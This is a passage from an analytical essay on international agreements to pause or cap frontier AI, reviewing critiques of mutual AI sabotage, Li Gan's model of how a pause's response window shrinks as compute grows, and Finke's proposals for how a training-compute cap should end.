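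Another objection, from Rehman and colleagues, is that a government could strike too early because bad intelligence led it to overestimate a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that has planned its attacks and announced what would trigger them is more likely to act on a false alarm. An official reading reports from a spy in an AI company may also have no second source, unlike the officers on duty in 1979, who could check their warning with the radar sites.

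Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough if AI sped up AI research. But if Wildeford and Delaney are right, both countries would have less reason to race or to bomb a data centre.

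MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can see. Other critics want to make losing less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach from the Cold War, when each superpower gained confidence from forces that could survive a first strike.

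In the payoff example, resilience raises the value of losing. If that value rose from 2 to 4, a country that put the risk at 45 percent would do slightly better by holding back, even if its rival raced. Resilience would not stop a government that put the risk at 20 percent and wanted to win.

### Gan's model of the response window

Sabotage and inspections both work only if a government finds out in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long a government would have to find out under an agreement to pause frontier AI. He had in mind Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

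The model begins with a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion (learning from the leader's work), which at first provides 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer, so it slows down and needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

Now suppose both countries pause. The gap between their systems stays the same, but the countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. Four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so research speed at a given capability doubles every year. If the follower secretly resumed work a year into the pause, it would catch up in 8.6 months, or in 5.7 months if it resumed after two years. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

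The follower will cheat if the expected payoff is higher than that of cooperating. Gan assigns a payoff of 2.5 to cooperation, 3.2 to a breakout that the rival fails to answer, and 1 to the open race that follows if the rival discovers the breakout in time. Compared with cooperating, cheating loses 1.5 if caught and gains 0.7 if not, so a 32 percent chance of discovery within the window for a response is just enough to deter it. If inspectors make *m* discoveries a month on average, the chance of discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so if the window is halved, *m* must double to keep the same chance.

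Monitoring costs money, and no country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1, so each will spend at most 1.5. The table shows how the cost of monitoring rises.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Average time to a discovery that would still deter | Monitoring cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 |
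| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. After that, each country would rather race than pay for enough inspections, although neither has moved any closer to the other's capability. The results are sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the basic example | Cooperation holds until |
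|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | It never starts |
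| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | Month 12.4 |

Gan's pause lasts 36 months. Month 31.8 is not a breaking point because only 4.2 months remain, too few for a party that cheated to catch up before the scheduled restart.

Shared safety research helps because the agreement requires it only while both sides comply. It makes cooperation safer and leaves a race as dangerous as before, so each side has more to lose by cheating. In the earlier payoff example, safety research undermined restraint because it also made racing safer.

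Gan also finds that an evenly matched rival leaves less time to respond, so an agreement with one needs more monitoring. Halving diffusion, for example by better protecting research secrets, would add 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time. American chip restrictions could have a similar effect by slowing China's own research. A wider American lead might therefore make a pause easier to sustain, if Beijing would still agree to one that kept it behind.

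### How much weight the dates can bear

The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra, code and editing and says he checked all of it. He calls the calibration illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and he had no evidence to guide his choice of the values that governments place on each outcome.

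Some of the model's assumptions favour cooperation. Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and inspections cost only money, so the model omits the danger Coe and Vaynman emphasise, that monitoring exposes secrets. Even where monitoring deters cheating, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Other assumptions make cooperation harder. For example, the countries cannot renegotiate, although Gan notes that repeated renewals could strengthen an agreement.

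His definition of a successful breakout is also debatable, because he counts the follower as winning as soon as it passes the leader's frozen system. In his simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day, while the leader waited out the full 36 months, would still lose the race to build AI better than human experts in every field. It would have nobody to learn from once it was ahead, and the leader would pass it after restarting. The shrinking window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to disable its rival.

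More surprisingly, the threat of a race can enforce an agreement in the model only if racing is dangerous enough for countries to want to avoid it, but not so dangerous that the leader would refuse to restart. The main example assumes milder risks than the scenario it is based on, where a full-speed race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At 80 percent, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The same is true in the payoff example when the risk is above 67 percent. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If racing carries a 28 percent risk, the countries gain so little from cooperating that they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

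The general mechanism is more persuasive than any of the dates. If two countries stop using their chips for research but keep buying more, either can resume faster than before, and the other has less time to react. An agreement could therefore keep this reaction time from shrinking by limiting the growth of compute as well as its use, though Gan takes that growth as given. Limiting growth would also help inspectors, but it would hurt the investments that AI companies and their shareholders care about most.

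### Months instead of years

Nuclear arsenals changed slowly enough for diplomats to more or less keep up. After SALT I, the estimated Soviet stockpile took about seven years to double. Gan assumes that compute doubles 14 times as fast. START I took effect more than three years after it was signed. In Gan's basic example, an AI pause that began on the day of signing would become unsustainable in about half that time.

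A 1989 American assessment of START verification, cited by Gan, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered, and responding in time. Mutual vulnerability made responding in time fairly easy. In an AI pause, officials might have to detect a secret programme, convince their leaders that it was real and restart their own programme, all within about six months.

New facilities can also be built quickly. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take 12 months. Washington and Beijing took about four months in 2026 just to get from promising a dialogue on AI to approving an incident channel.

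Diplomacy can move faster when a draft is ready, as one was for the 1963 test ban. An AI agreement would also need trained inspectors in place on the first day, and both governments would have to decide beforehand how to respond to a violation.

### How a limit should end

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, examined how agreements end, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None specifies how members would know it had achieved its purpose and could end. They mainly cover what happens if a member wants to leave. START I was to last 15 years, and either side could withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. New START had a similar clause, with three months' notice. The ABM Treaty had no end date, but the United States withdrew under a similar clause.

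Nuclear treaties did not need to define success, because hardly anyone was waiting for the benefits of more warheads. Many people expect large benefits from more advanced AI, so governments would want to know from the start when they could have those benefits. Finke assumes that NATO members and China have capped the compute used to train a model, and asks what should allow them to raise the cap.

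He finds fault with every simple way of deciding when the cap should end. If it ends on a fixed date, developers can spend the last months preparing to race. If it ends after a period without AI accidents, someone who wants to keep the cap can cause an accident, and a good record with restricted systems is little evidence that unrestricted ones are safe. A council of experts could judge when development had become safe, but governments might disagree with its view of the risks, and they would give up some sovereignty. No one can yet write a precise safety test that companies could not get around.

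Finke therefore recommends capping AI first and settling the conditions for relaxing the cap later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI systems beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also left the hard decisions until later, but it imposed no binding cuts in the meantime, and Finke thinks AI moves too fast to go without binding limits while members negotiate.

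A member could leave early because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. He chose this period to match the shortest time it takes to build a data centre, so that members could stay ahead if a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up. He would leave the clause out if every country able to build frontier AI had joined. He is wary of the clause because the United States left the ABM Treaty and North Korea left the NPT.

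Five years is much longer than any of the dates in Gan's examples, but Gan's model covers a complete pause, while a cap on training runs lets development continue. Leaving with notice is also less dangerous than cheating, because the other members can restart on the same day. For a full pause, Gan suggests either a detection standard that tightens over time or an earlier restart. Governments could combine these ideas by agreeing to a series of short terms and renewing each one only if inspectors could still detect a breakout fast enough.

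A scheduled restart has its own danger if countries keep buying chips during the pause. At the growth rate Gan assumes, each country would have 64 times as much compute after 36 months, and its research would resume at eight times its earlier speed. He still expects the pause to reduce the risk greatly, because both countries would have spent three years on safety research. But most of that benefit depends on his assumption that the first country to finish can make the other's systems safe. If it doesn't hold, even a two-year pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 7 percent if it does.
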